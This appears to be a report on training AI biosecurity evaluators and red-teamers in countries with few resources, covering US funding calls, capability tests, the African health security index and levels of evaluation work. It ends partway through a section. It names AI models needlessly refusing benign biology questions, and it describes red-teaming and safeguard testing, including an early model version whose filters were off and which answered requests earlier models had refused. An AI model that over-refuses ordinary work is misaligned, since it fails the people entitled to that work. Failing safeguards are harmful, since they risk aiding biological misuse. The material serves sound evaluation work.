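# Training AI biosecurity evaluators and red-teamers in countries with limited resources

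## What AI biosecurity evaluation is and why countries with limited resources are involved

AI biosecurity evaluation tests whether AI systems could help someone cause biological harm and whether the safeguards against this are effective. Developers do some of this testing before they release a model, and independent organisations and a few governments do additional testing. Some governments, institutes and charities fund or teach this work in other countries that have few specialists and little money. The partner institution is the ministry, agency, laboratory, university or association that receives the help.

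Programmes that deal specifically with AI are few and recent. They borrow from older programmes in laboratory training and in cooperative threat reduction, government-funded work with other countries to prevent misuse of weapons-relevant materials and skills. A common design is train-the-trainer, in which the first trainees prepare to teach others in their own country. Much of the evidence on whether such training works comes from the older programmes and applies to AI only by analogy. For both kinds of programme, the output (the people trained) is distinct from the outcome (what those people then do differently) and the impact (how that change affects the risk).

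### Biosecurity, biosafety and two kinds of AI model

Biosafety aims to prevent and contain accidents with biological agents, through measures such as wearing gloves, sterilising waste and knowing what to do after a spill. Biosecurity aims to prevent the theft, misuse or deliberate release of those agents, and the misuse of knowledge about them. Its measures include locking freezers, keeping an inventory of their contents and checking who holds the keys. Courses often teach the two together, but an employee can still steal a sample from a laboratory with a spotless safety record. Dual-use research of concern is legitimate scientific work that someone could also use to cause harm.

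The AI systems also differ. A general model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from material on every subject and answers in words, or acts as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra distinguishes the two by their output: some biological tools produce DNA and RNA sequences, while a chatbot produces text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such biological models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to compose complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria, not people.

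Anyone who can write a question can begin to test a chatbot by checking whether it refuses. A biological sequence model doesn't converse, so the evaluator has to judge the designs it produces, which takes computational biology and sometimes a laboratory. Size is also not much of a guide to which biological models deserve attention, since Hindustan Times notes that a fairly light model tuned on good biological data can do specialised design work.

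### Testing a capability, attacking a safeguard, running one

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, here on tasks relevant to biological misuse. The method can be harmless. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's description of a test named Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. In each trial, the model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the results were private, the model could not have read them during training. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

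Red-teamers make authorised attempts to get an AI system or its safeguards to fail, so that someone can repair the fault. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as refusal training, output filters, user vetting or logging. For example, a school might instruct its revision chatbot not to reveal next week's quiz answers. With the school's permission, a red-teamer tries to get the answers, records each attempt and reply, gives the log to whoever maintains the chatbot, and tries again after the repair.

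SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the same cycle on a real product, but with a fixed set of requests instead of free-form attacks. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, received early access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the filters around the model switched off, one early version refused only 2.1% of a set of requests that earlier models, also without filters, had refused every time. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout, so one layer of protection had failed while another still worked. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A team with two or three part-time staff would struggle to keep to that timetable.

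Deploying a safeguard means running it daily on real users. One example is OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numerical parameters that fix how a model behaves) as the general model GPT-6 Astra, with no added training, so it is not a biological AI model in the sense above. OpenAI changed what the model will answer and who may use it. An applicant must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use, and governance and control of access. An approved applicant must limit access to authorised users and have a qualified person review the results before they inform an experiment, a publication or a major decision. The customer therefore runs part of the safeguard, and a public health laboratory that wanted the model would need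 staff who could do this.

A safeguard can also block harmless questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of 542 prompts, which range from the highest-risk topics, through ones that SecureBio would open to verified researchers, to ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about. SecureBio scores a model both on the hazardous prompts it refuses and on the benign ones it answers. It repeats the test because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Anyone who relied on a launch report would have missed that change. Needless refusals probably hurt a laboratory that has no specialists of its own more than a rich one.

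### What AI systems can do in biology in late 2026

OpenAI grades its models by level of risk, and the highest level is Critical, followed by High. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the model, has separate sets of biology tests for these two levels. OpenAI rates both versions of GPT-6.2 as High for biological and chemical capability, in a passage from the card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

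That is a developer's assessment of its own model, but independent results are consistent with it. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6% and about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens but worse on two others, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change between the two models.

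Such percentages depend heavily on how the tester treats refusals. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right on a test of biological-risk knowledge, while GPT-6 Astra got 63.3%. The two models share the same weights, so the gap is very unlikely to reflect a difference in knowledge. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%. To estimate how much knowledge refusals may hide, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raises Rosalind to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicative of High capability. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the count. Both methods are defensible, but comparing a figure from one with a figure from the other is misleading. Smaller mistakes also affect scores. OpenAI had to lower one of SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2% because that model had used web search in the test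 and the models it was compared with had not.

Other tests go beyond questions and answers. SecureBio asked a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. It scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, in some cases beating the published baseline. A capable general model can therefore do some of the work of building a specialised one. Sequitur Research had the model carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three benign organisms, without further steering. OpenAI says, in the text that Turner reproduces, that it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result on this simulation.

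Other evidence suggests limits to what the models can do. OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to look for new threat ideas using a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and they judged it weak at combining known concepts into anything novel. OpenAI calls this red-teaming, but because the model had no safeguards, the exercise measured its capability. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could be dangerous. Such findings are an information hazard, which is true information that could enable harm if it spread. Some test questions are information hazards too. In a 2025 laboratory trial with novices, language models often gave wrong advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

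The best models seem to answer written questions about laboratory work better than most specialists do. It is less clear how much they would help a particular person do that work, and OpenAI cautions that its tests measure specific abilities, not the whole capacity to cause harm. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support weapons development, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported.

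### Why the work reaches beyond the countries that build AI

Vetting, filtering and logging work because the developer runs the model on its own computers and can see who is using it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer's filters and logs don't apply to downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can also change what the model refuses to do. The developer's location therefore has little effect on where misuse could happen. Open weights also help evaluators, because an institution with enough computing power can test the model without asking for early access.

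The number of laboratories is also growing, which is good for public health and means there are more facilities to secure. NTI's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), the report of the 2026 Africa Health Security Index, found that 76% of African countries have a national laboratory that undergoes external quality review, up from 58% in 2021. At least seven have an active market in made-to-order DNA, and none has a law requiring anyone to check the orders against lists of known pathogens and toxins. Wilmot James of Brown University's Pandemic Center told SABC News in *Africa's expanding laboratories outpace biosecurity safeguards* (2026) that many laboratories built during Covid-19 now need better security systems and people trained to run them.

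The evaluators are mostly based near the developers. OpenAI, SecureBio and RAND are all American. Hindustan Times describes Britain as the first country to set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. These examples are not a full count, but they suggest that little of the work happens elsewhere. That distance makes it harder to check whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Hausa or Amharic, and to know which local laboratories and suppliers a misuser could reach. NTI, the American charity that co-leads the index, recommends a continental AI Safety Institute for Africa that would evaluate models and manage access to dual-use ones. A commentary in Daily Maverick (2026) lists AI among the pressures that Africa's next biosecurity leaders must prepare for.

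### The starting point in Africa

The index is the best recent measure of the existing capacity that a partner institution in Africa would build on. Brown University (2026) developed it with NTI and others and announced it on 22 July 2026. It scores 54 countries from 0 to 100, using data from June 2025 to January 2026. The average overall score, which covers areas from hospitals to surveillance, was 41.5. The three indicators closest to this report's subject scored far lower.

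| Indicator | Average in 2026 | What the questions cover | Countries with a national law or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 14.9 | Legislation, secure storage and inventories, staff training and checks, transport, cross-border transfers | 14 |
| Biosafety | 18.2 | Legislation, an enforcement agency, staff training | 10 |
| Dual-use research | 1.9 | Reviews of current research, an oversight law and agency, screening of DNA orders | None that requires oversight |

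Hayley Severance of NTI put the average African biosecurity score in 2021 at 6, according to SABC News. South Africa also started at 6 and reached 54. Averaged over the continent's 54 countries, its gain accounts for about a tenth of the continental rise. The number of countries with biosecurity training for laboratory staff grew from 14 to 21, but NTI describes the programmes as ad hoc rather than compulsory, referring to most of them in one passage and all of them in another. Dual-use oversight was also rare worldwide, with 94% of countries lacking such measures in 2021.

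The scores mainly reflect what a country has publicly documented. For example, NTI's *Methodology* (2026) gives a country three points if it requires drug tests, background checks and psychological tests for staff who work near sensitive materials, two points if it requires two of these and one if it requires one. The researchers used only public sources, so a government that keeps its biosecurity rules confidential scores lower than it should, and NTI warns that a zero does not mean a country has no capacity. Some of the rise since 2021 could come from better publication. However, the comparison uses a consistent scale, because the researchers rescored the earlier years and recalculated them for the 54 African countries alone.

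The researchers found no biosecurity law or regulation in 40 of the 54 countries. This is a problem for anyone who plans to train evaluators, because an evaluator in one of those 40 countries who discovered that a model gave dangerous help might have no domestic authority with the power to act on the report. The index does not cover Asia or Latin America, and none of its three indicators concerns AI.

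## What training programmes have been funded and taught

The US State Department has published detailed terms for this kind of training in a series of notices inviting organisations to apply for funding. The notices show what the Department wants to fund, but training can follow only after it selects applicants and signs awards, and may not happen even then. Awards under all seven notices described here depend on the availability of funds. Most of the seven concern laboratories, and the Department requests tests of biological AI models in only two.

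### The Biosecurity Engagement Program

The Biosecurity Engagement Program, part of the U.S. Department of State's Office of Cooperative Threat Reduction, offered up to $15 million in total for about five 15-month awards through the funding call *Build Partner Capabilities to Counter Global Biological Threats*. Applications were due by 17 January 2025 and had to address at least one of nine objectives.

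The objective on risk assessment sets out the most complete training. The recipient teaches staff at a partner laboratory or data repository to assess biosecurity risks and gives them tools to do so. The staff then assess their own institution, and a small grant pays to close the gaps they find, through a new written procedure, security equipment or training on insider threats (misuse by an institution's own employees). A veterinary laboratory might discover that former employees' key cards still open its freezer room and use the grant to replace the access system. Finally, the trained staff teach others and press for better risk management in their institution or government.

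Trainees who find a fault under this scheme also get some money to repair it. AI evaluators would be in a weaker position, because the faults they find are usually in somebody else's product, such as a chatbot, and a ministry has to ask the developer to fix them.

Under the other objectives, recipients could prepare people for internationally recognised exams in biorisk management, which combines biosafety and biosecurity, or help biosafety associations write a curriculum and teach it to their members. They could also train laboratories in cybersecurity, help governments write rules for genomic data, or teach researchers to check prospective collaborators before sharing anything with them. One objective was to help countries take part in the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged biological attacks. The intended participants included government leaders, laboratory managers,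 technicians, first responders and students. None of the nine objectives mentions AI, although the checks on collaborators resemble the user vetting that some AI developers now do.

U.S. Department of State staff would work with recipients to select participants and would review event agendas, so that the content suited each country's needs and skill level. Recipients also had to measure partners' capacity before and after the training.

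### How the programme's aims changed

The U.S. Department of State's *Countering Biological Weapons Threats* (2025) offered another $15 million through the programme a few months later. This time the Department expected to make ten awards, all related to ongoing work that a departmental review had recommended continuing. An organisation without an existing project was therefore unlikely to win one, even if it met the formal conditions.

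In January, the programme aimed to reduce global biological threats by protecting pathogens, data and laboratories from misuse, and by helping foreign partners develop their own policies and technical skills. By the middle of the year, its stated purpose was to stop US adversaries from developing biological weapons or using them against Americans. It was also meant to protect American biotechnology and intellectual property, help American companies compete with China, and promote US laboratory standards abroad. The change is partly in emphasis, since the January notice also gave threats to the United States and its allies as the reason for the work.

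Recipients could still train laboratory staff, pay for targeted security upgrades, improve the maintenance of high-containment laboratories and strengthen oversight of research. However, the U.S. Department of State dropped the objective on risk assessment, the requirement that trainees teach others, and support for certification exams and for local "champions" who would lead training in their own institutions. Recipients could presumably still include these elements, but the Department no longer asked for them, and they were the parts most likely to leave a partner able to run its own courses.

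In early 2026, the programme's work appeared as one line of a much larger notice, the U.S. Department of State's *CTR Non-Proliferation Programing*, with a deadline of 6 March. The notice gives a total of about $110 million, while the department's listing on the government's grants website, *2026 CTR Non-Proliferation Programing* (2026), gives $105 million for about 50 awards of between $250,000 and $10 million. Neither total is comparable with the earlier $15 million, because the money also covers chemical weapons, drones in Iraq, North Korean sanctions evasion and the export of small nuclear reactors.

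Recipients under the biology line would teach partners to recognise exploitative research agreements, vet investors and customers, protect biological data and investigate alleged attacks. The line mentions AI once, as a possible tool for strengthening compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. A separate line covers protecting AI, quantum computing and semiconductors from theft. One of its objectives is to train security and personnel staff at data centres that use advanced American AI chips. Neither line includes testing whether an AI system could help someone cause biological harm. An applicant could perhaps present evaluation training as a tool for treaty compliance, but that would stretch the wording.

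The U.S. Department of State also ranked six world regions by priority for the whole notice, with the Western Hemisphere first and Africa last. For biology, it put the Western Hemisphere and East Asia and the Pacific first, followed by Europe and South and Central Asia, but allowed that priority countries might lie elsewhere. Applicants who contributed to the costs would rank higher, which was not the case in either 2025 competition. Partner institutions with little money would find it harder to contribute. Projects are expected to start on 1 January 2027, so the notice is not evidence that any training was delivered in 2026.

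The U.S. Department of State's biological policy staff ran a smaller competition, *Effectively Strengthening Safety and Security of Biological Research Globally*, which offered $2 million for a single 24-month award and had a deadline of 11 August 2025. About 40% would go to improving the operation and maintenance of high-containment laboratories, with at least two regional workshops in Latin America. Another 40% would pay for workshops on national oversight of potentially dangerous pathogen research, using updated US policies as the model. The last 20% would help coordinate research into which biosafety practices work, because the Department considered that many are based on "what seems to work". Oversight of this kind is one of the widest gaps in Africa, but none of the 14 priority countries is African. The programme description doesn't mention AI.

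### The notices on AI models

Another office, the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, has given AI more attention. It runs projects to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including some projects that deal with unusual or unforeseen circumstances.

The U.S. Department of State's funding notice *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, which had a deadline of 31 May 2024, offered $2 million over 12 to 18 months. The recipient would first bring together specialists from government, industry and universities to agree on methods of protecting AI systems against theft and leaks, and run workshops or training exercises on those methods. It would then test them at an AI developer outside the United States. The work might include screening for insider threats, managing software vulnerabilities and giving different users different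 levels of access. The training would cover how to protect a model, and participants could complete it without questioning the model about biology.

The next competition, the U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, closed on 12 November 2024. The Fund offered $4 million for up to three awards lasting 24 months. AI-enabled molecular models help design molecules, including new drugs. The Fund was concerned that the same methods could identify dangerous chemicals and biological molecules, and that few researchers knew this.

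The objectives include most of the work that a biosecurity evaluator does. Recipients could:

- find the foreign researchers, companies and governments that work on such models
- assess training data, model designs and computing systems for weaknesses that someone could exploit
- test existing safeguards and develop new ones
- pilot new ways to evaluate specialised models at different stages, from development to use
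- run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario and decide how they would respond
- mentor foreign partners and help them become trainers
- set up the conditions for routine evaluation and red-teaming by specialists around the world.

The remaining objectives were to publish guidelines or software tools and to find beneficial uses of AI, such as detecting illicit work with chemical or biological materials. The Fund would favour projects that reduced the threat within the first year of funding.

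However, the U.S. Department of State let applicants propose a "clearly defined, targeted subset" of the list, and it wanted mentorship and trainer development only "as necessary". A recipient could meet the terms by assessing some training data, writing a guide and holding a workshop to promote it, without anyone in a partner institution testing a model. The notice is good evidence that the Fund wanted to support this kind of training, but much weaker evidence that anyone received it.

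The Fund ran the competition again in 2026, under the same title and with the same $4 million. In *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, which had a deadline of 21 July, the Fund anticipated two to five awards of up to 24 months. The U.S. Department of State's 2026 listing for the competition gives three as the expected number. Five equal awards would be $800,000 each, which is not much for two years of technical assessment, new safeguards and international workshops. The option to choose a subset of these activities probably makes the budget workable.

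The technical requirements became more specific in the second round. The U.S. Department of State asked for safeguards that remain effective on open-weight models and reduce a model's other abilities as little as possible. Filters on a developer's servers can't meet the first condition, so a recipient would need a safeguard that stays with the model and would have to test whether it still works after a user changes the parameters. The Fund asked evaluators to look for dual-use capabilities as well as weaknesses. As an example of a beneficial tool, it suggested screening that uses the function of a DNA sequence, protein or chemical to predict whether it would be harmful.

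The Fund's policy framing changed too. In 2024, the Fund wanted projects to build on the G7 countries' code of conduct for advanced AI and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2026, it instead asked that specialists who understood international approaches to AI help ensure that the results protected national security. The wording on mentorship, trainer development and routine red-teaming barely changed.

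### Which countries the notices name

Five of the seven notices list countries for the work on biology or AI models. None of the lists excludes other countries, but they show where the Department expected to spend the money.

| Application deadline | Subject | Total offered | Countries named | In Africa | In Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | AI molecular models | $4 million | 12 | 0 | 0 |
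| January 2025 | Laboratory biosecurity | $15 million | 41 | 15 | 4 |
| July 2025 | Laboratory biosecurity | $15 million | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| August 2025 | Research safety and oversight | $2 million | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| July 2026 | AI molecular models | $4 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In January 2025, the Biosecurity Engagement Program's country list consisted mostly of low- and middle-income countries, such as Ethiopia, Sierra Leone, Tajikistan and Yemen. Six months later, the programme had dropped 11 of the 15 African countries, including Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania. It had kept the Democratic Republic of Congo, Gabon, Guinea and Kenya, and added Morocco.

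The U.S. Department of State named 12 countries in the first competition on molecular models. Eleven have high incomes, such as Canada, Denmark, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and the other is India. In 2026 the department kept all 12 and added Armenia, Australia, Azerbaijan, Greece, Poland and Saudi Arabia. Only four of these 18 countries (Greece, India, Singapore and South Korea) are also on the Biosecurity Engagement Program's list of January 2025.

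The difference is sensible in that the Fund wants to reach the people who build and use molecular models, and most of them work in countries with large research budgets. A workshop in Denmark or Japan may well lead to safer models sooner than one in Guinea. But the Department therefore named the poorest countries for training in laboratory security and richer ones for training in AI evaluation. Applicants to the Fund could propose other countries, such as Kenya or Peru, if they gave their reasons.

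### Who may lead a project

Foreign charities, universities and public bodies could apply directly to both of the Biosecurity Engagement Program's 2025 competitions. They could also lead the Fund's 2024 project on the security of AI developers. The two competitions on molecular models required an American lead applicant. In 2024, the U.S. Department of State invited international organisations in its summary but left them off the list of eligible applicants.

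According to the U.S. Department of State's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a foreign organisation can't apply on its own, but it can receive part of the award through the American lead as a subrecipient. The two can apply together as a consortium, or the lead can identify the subrecipient at the award stage.

The lead has much more influence over the work than a subrecipient does. Under the 2026 terms, U.S. Department of State officials would review progress every quarter with the lead's key staff, advise on which partners and workshop participants to involve, and approve work plans and workshop materials. A ministry that joins as a subrecipient would do well to settle its role in writing before the lead submits the proposal, including which of its staff will learn to run tests and whether they may keep the tools afterwards.

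A subrecipient also needs an identification number and an active entry in the US government's register of award recipients, and getting these can take four to eight weeks (U.S. Department of State, 2026). The molecular models competition was on the grants website by 2 June and closed seven weeks later (U.S. Department of State, 2026). An institution that began looking for an American partner only when the notice appeared would have had to hurry, although the option to join at the award stage gives it some leeway.

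Organisations that are eligible to lead a bid can still find it hard to do so. For the mid-2025 competition, the U.S. Department of State required every document in English, every budget in dollars, and a monitoring plan with quarterly targets for each indicator. The smallest award was $250,000. In its 2024 competition on AI security, the department gave 20% of the marks for performance on earlier grants and 10% for organisational capability. Such rules favour large contractors with a history of federal awards over a university biosafety office applying for the first time. Both might still prefer a joint bid, since the contractor needs local knowledge and the university needs someone to handle the paperwork.

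### Awards and results

Much less is public about what happened after the deadlines. The listings on the grants website give the expected number of awards but don't name the winners. The U.S. Department of State's listing for *Countering Biological Weapons Threats* (2025), for example, gives an opening date of 30 May 2025, a closing date of 30 July and ten expected awards. Web searches turn up no named recipient for either of the two competitions on molecular models. The Fund may still have made awards, because the government records its spending in a separate database, USAspending, and recipients don't always announce their grants.

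The Fund does finance training of an older kind. CRDF Global, an American non-profit organisation, announced that it had received a $7 million agreement from the Fund to help police, companies and others abroad prevent, detect and respond to chemical and biological terrorism. The award is confirmed and is larger than the amount offered in either competition on molecular models, but it is not for an AI project. The announcement describes the planned work and doesn't establish how many people CRDF Global trained or what they learned.

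There is also one finished product, a research agenda on applied biosafety, which is part of laboratory safety. An international group of experts developed it in 2025 with funding from the U.S. Department of State, according to the Department's notice of August 2025. The new award would pay for the next phase.

The mid-2025 competition also gives indirect evidence of delivery. The U.S. Department of State tied the ten expected awards to ongoing work, so projects under the Biosecurity Engagement Program must have been running by then. There is no such evidence for the two competitions on molecular models, and no documentation that either led to trained evaluators.

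### Courses and forums that include AI

Outside the State Department, short courses and international meetings have brought AI into biosecurity training. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, an intergovernmental research organisation, held a course for 16 professionals in May 2026. The Asia Centre for Health Security, in Singapore, held workshops for 34 delegates from 13 countries in September 2025.

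The programmes were also small. The Asia Centre's figure averages between two and three delegates per country, which is enough to start a network but too few to staff an evaluation team in each. Attendance figures also don't show whether participants tested an AI system themselves. In a hands-on course, each participant would put a set of harmless questions to a model, score the answers against a written standard, compare the scores with a colleague's and write up the result. A lecture on AI risks or a scenario discussion can change what people worry about without teaching them how to do this. Both kinds of event are useful, but a funder that wants evaluators should ask for the exercise sheets and participants' scored results before counting a course as evaluation training.

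NTI's AIxBio Global Forum brings together AI and biosecurity specialists from different countries. It has a working group on evaluation, so its members may influence how others carry out tests, but it is not a course for beginners. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that OpenAI gave NTI a grant for an international system to share information about biosecurity threats from AI. A partner institution could use such a system to learn which threats to look for, but it would still need staff who could judge whether a warning applied to the models used in its country.

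In Africa, the main continental programme is the Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative of Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. It trains and certifies specialists and helps governments develop biosafety and biosecurity laws. The training is for laboratories, but an AI module could use the programme's working relations with health ministries and its system for certifying people across borders, which a new AI course would otherwise have to build. Someone would first have to work out which tests a laboratory specialist with no computing background could learn to run.

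## Deciding what a partner institution should learn to do

A grant for AI evaluation can pay for anything from reading published reports to running a trial with hundreds of volunteers. A partner institution has to find work that its staff can do, that it can afford to repeat, and whose results it has the legal power to act on. It also has to decide whether the country needs this work more than, for example, an inventory of its laboratory freezers.

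### Five levels of work

The table lists the levels from cheapest to most expensive. The times are planning estimates, because published costs are hard to find, especially for the last three levels. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes red-teaming as expensive and time-consuming, but a ministry needs figures to draw up a budget.

| Level | People | Computing and model access | Time |
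|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read other bodies' evaluation reports critically | A biologist and someone comfortable with statistics, both part-time | An internet connection | A few days per report |
| 2. Sort biological AI models by concern | The same two, plus someone who can follow papers on computational biology | A spreadsheet in secure storage | Two to four weeks for a first list, then regular updates |
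| 3. Run existing tests on open-weight models | A programmer, and a biologist to check the scoring | A strong graphics card for small models, a rented server for large ones | One to three months for the first test |
| 4. Design new tests | Several subject specialists, a test designer, someone in charge of security, and outside experts to compare with the models | As for level 3, often with access that only developers can give | Six months to a year |
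| 5. Run uplift studies | A trial team, a statistician, an ethics board and many volunteers | Accounts for the volunteers who use AI, and perhaps a teaching laboratory | A year or more |

Critical reading is hard because developers use similar words for different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the levels of biological capability that the main companies treat as serious. OpenAI's High level covers meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers significant help to people with basic technical training, while Google DeepMind's covers additional harm on a severe scale by actors with low to medium resources. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold without crossing another's.

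A company's risk label for a model is also not always a test result. OpenAI treated its GPT-5 model as High in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it belonged in that category. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy no longer specifies in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, so outside readers have less to check the company's verdict against.

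Readers also need to trace figures to their source. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) includes the transcript of a February 2026 panel in India, where one speaker said that an OpenAI model had outperformed expert virologists "by 94%" at solving laboratory problems. The original result was almost certainly that the model outscored 94% of the virologists, which doesn't show how large the gap was. Checking the figure takes perhaps ten minutes and could keep an official from badly misinforming a minister.

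The date of a report also matters. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the studies then available were at an early stage and often speculative. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI systems can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies still need to confirm this. Someone who had read only the 2024 review would give out-of-date advice.

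Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* recommends sorting biological AI models by reviewing published literature. Officials first list the capabilities that could be dangerous and estimate how much risk each would create. They then read the papers on released models for signs of those capabilities. The review requires no experiments and creates no new hazardous knowledge, but Halstead advises against publishing the results because they could draw attention to dangerous information.

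*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the effort involved. It describes what a team of five, including people from the Asia Centre for Health Security and a university in Bangladesh, did for a three-day hackathon. Starting from a public dataset of 361 protein engineering models, the team traced 103 to a country, including 42 to the United States and 11 to Britain, and compared those two countries' rules. The team warned that its dataset omitted some influential models and classed others as general-purpose. About 15 person-days of work therefore produced a useful but incomplete survey of a single category, with no score for how dangerous each model was.

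A team needs a programmer to run existing tests on open-weight models, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. Suitable tests are hard to find. Some question sets are information hazards, so their owners restrict access. A refusal test, such as the one in *BioTIER* (2026), is of little use for most biological AI models, because they have no mechanism for refusing requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Testing what a biological model can do is also riskier than testing a chatbot. Halstead points out that the tester may produce new dangerous information, and that confirming it could require a hazardous experiment. At this level, a small team would do better to test general models.

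A partner institution could also learn whether results from English-language safety tests hold in its own region, which developers may not know. According to Digital Watch, Geetha, a policy specialist from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, told a panel that leading language models had failed on more than 20% to 30% of the risks in a safety benchmark for Southeast Asia. She didn't name the benchmark, which seems to cover safety in general, so the result isn't evidence about biology. It does suggest that results from English-language tests may not carry over.

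A new test has to be safe, hard and easy to score, and it needs a human result for comparison. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* used three objectively scored tasks that stand in for parts of a risk pathway. Every model tested beat the median human expert on all three, and on two of the tasks at least one model got a perfect score in every run. Once a model gets perfect scores, the test can't show whether the next model is better. A partner institution could spend a year designing a test and find that it was already too easy.

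Uplift studies need many volunteers. Suppose 20% of people can complete a harmless laboratory task with the internet alone, and researchers want to know whether an AI system raises this to 40%. With the usual statistical settings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), they need about 80 people in each group. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, they need about 200 in each. Few small institutions could organise a study of this size alone, but one could recruit and supervise some of the volunteers for a larger study.

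### The RAND Europe index of biological tools

An institution that wants to sort models can use an existing method. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026) explains how they did it.

The researchers defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation. They found 1,131 tools: 890 in the literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. Of these, 367 seemed to have capabilities near the frontier, and from those the researchers selected 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities. Each tool's score combines those capabilities with its maturity and availability, so a tool that anyone can download should rank above an equally capable one that its developer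 has not released.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning each needs a closer look. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 61.5% of the high-concern tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

The researchers selected the 57 tools from the most advanced ones, and the 57 make up about 5% of all the tools they found. The results therefore don't mean that nearly a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. Halstead thinks that most present limited risks.

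The researchers also left out the names of the 57 tools, and Manlangit and colleagues think they did so deliberately to avoid an information hazard. An agency therefore can't look up the model that a local university uses. It can apply the method on a small scale by listing the tools in use locally, assigning each to one of the eight categories, and judging from published papers what the tool could contribute to misuse, how well it works and how widely available it is. A specialist then reviews the tools that score high on all three. The agency should keep the finished list confidential to avoid the same hazard.

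A biosecurity specialist on the Indian panel, whom the moderator called Suryesh, offered a simpler rule for a first sort of the tools. According to Digital Watch, he would put tools trained on virus data in a higher category than tools that deal only with harmless animals. The rule is crude, but an inspector could apply it without a computing background.

Any such ranking depends on who has the tool and what else they have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) rates protein design as a moderate risk generally, but as a leading concern when the user can also obtain synthetic DNA. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that contribute materially to work such as biological design and engineering, especially when AI agents use them. The agency's list should therefore record whether a laboratory orders synthetic DNA and whether it lets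 an AI agent operate its tools.

The list also goes out of date. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, according to Zakaria. A speaker who had helped with RAND Europe's recommendations told the Indian panel that governments and independent researchers should repeat the assessment every six months. RAND is developing a successor that it will update continuously, with summaries on a public website and more detailed assessments for "trusted government audiences". A small agency should ask early what it has to do to qualify as a trusted audience. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools, although it won't certify that a tool is safe.

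### A needs assessment, step by step

Before it commits to any of the five levels, an institution needs to know how useful the results would be. It can find this out without running any models.

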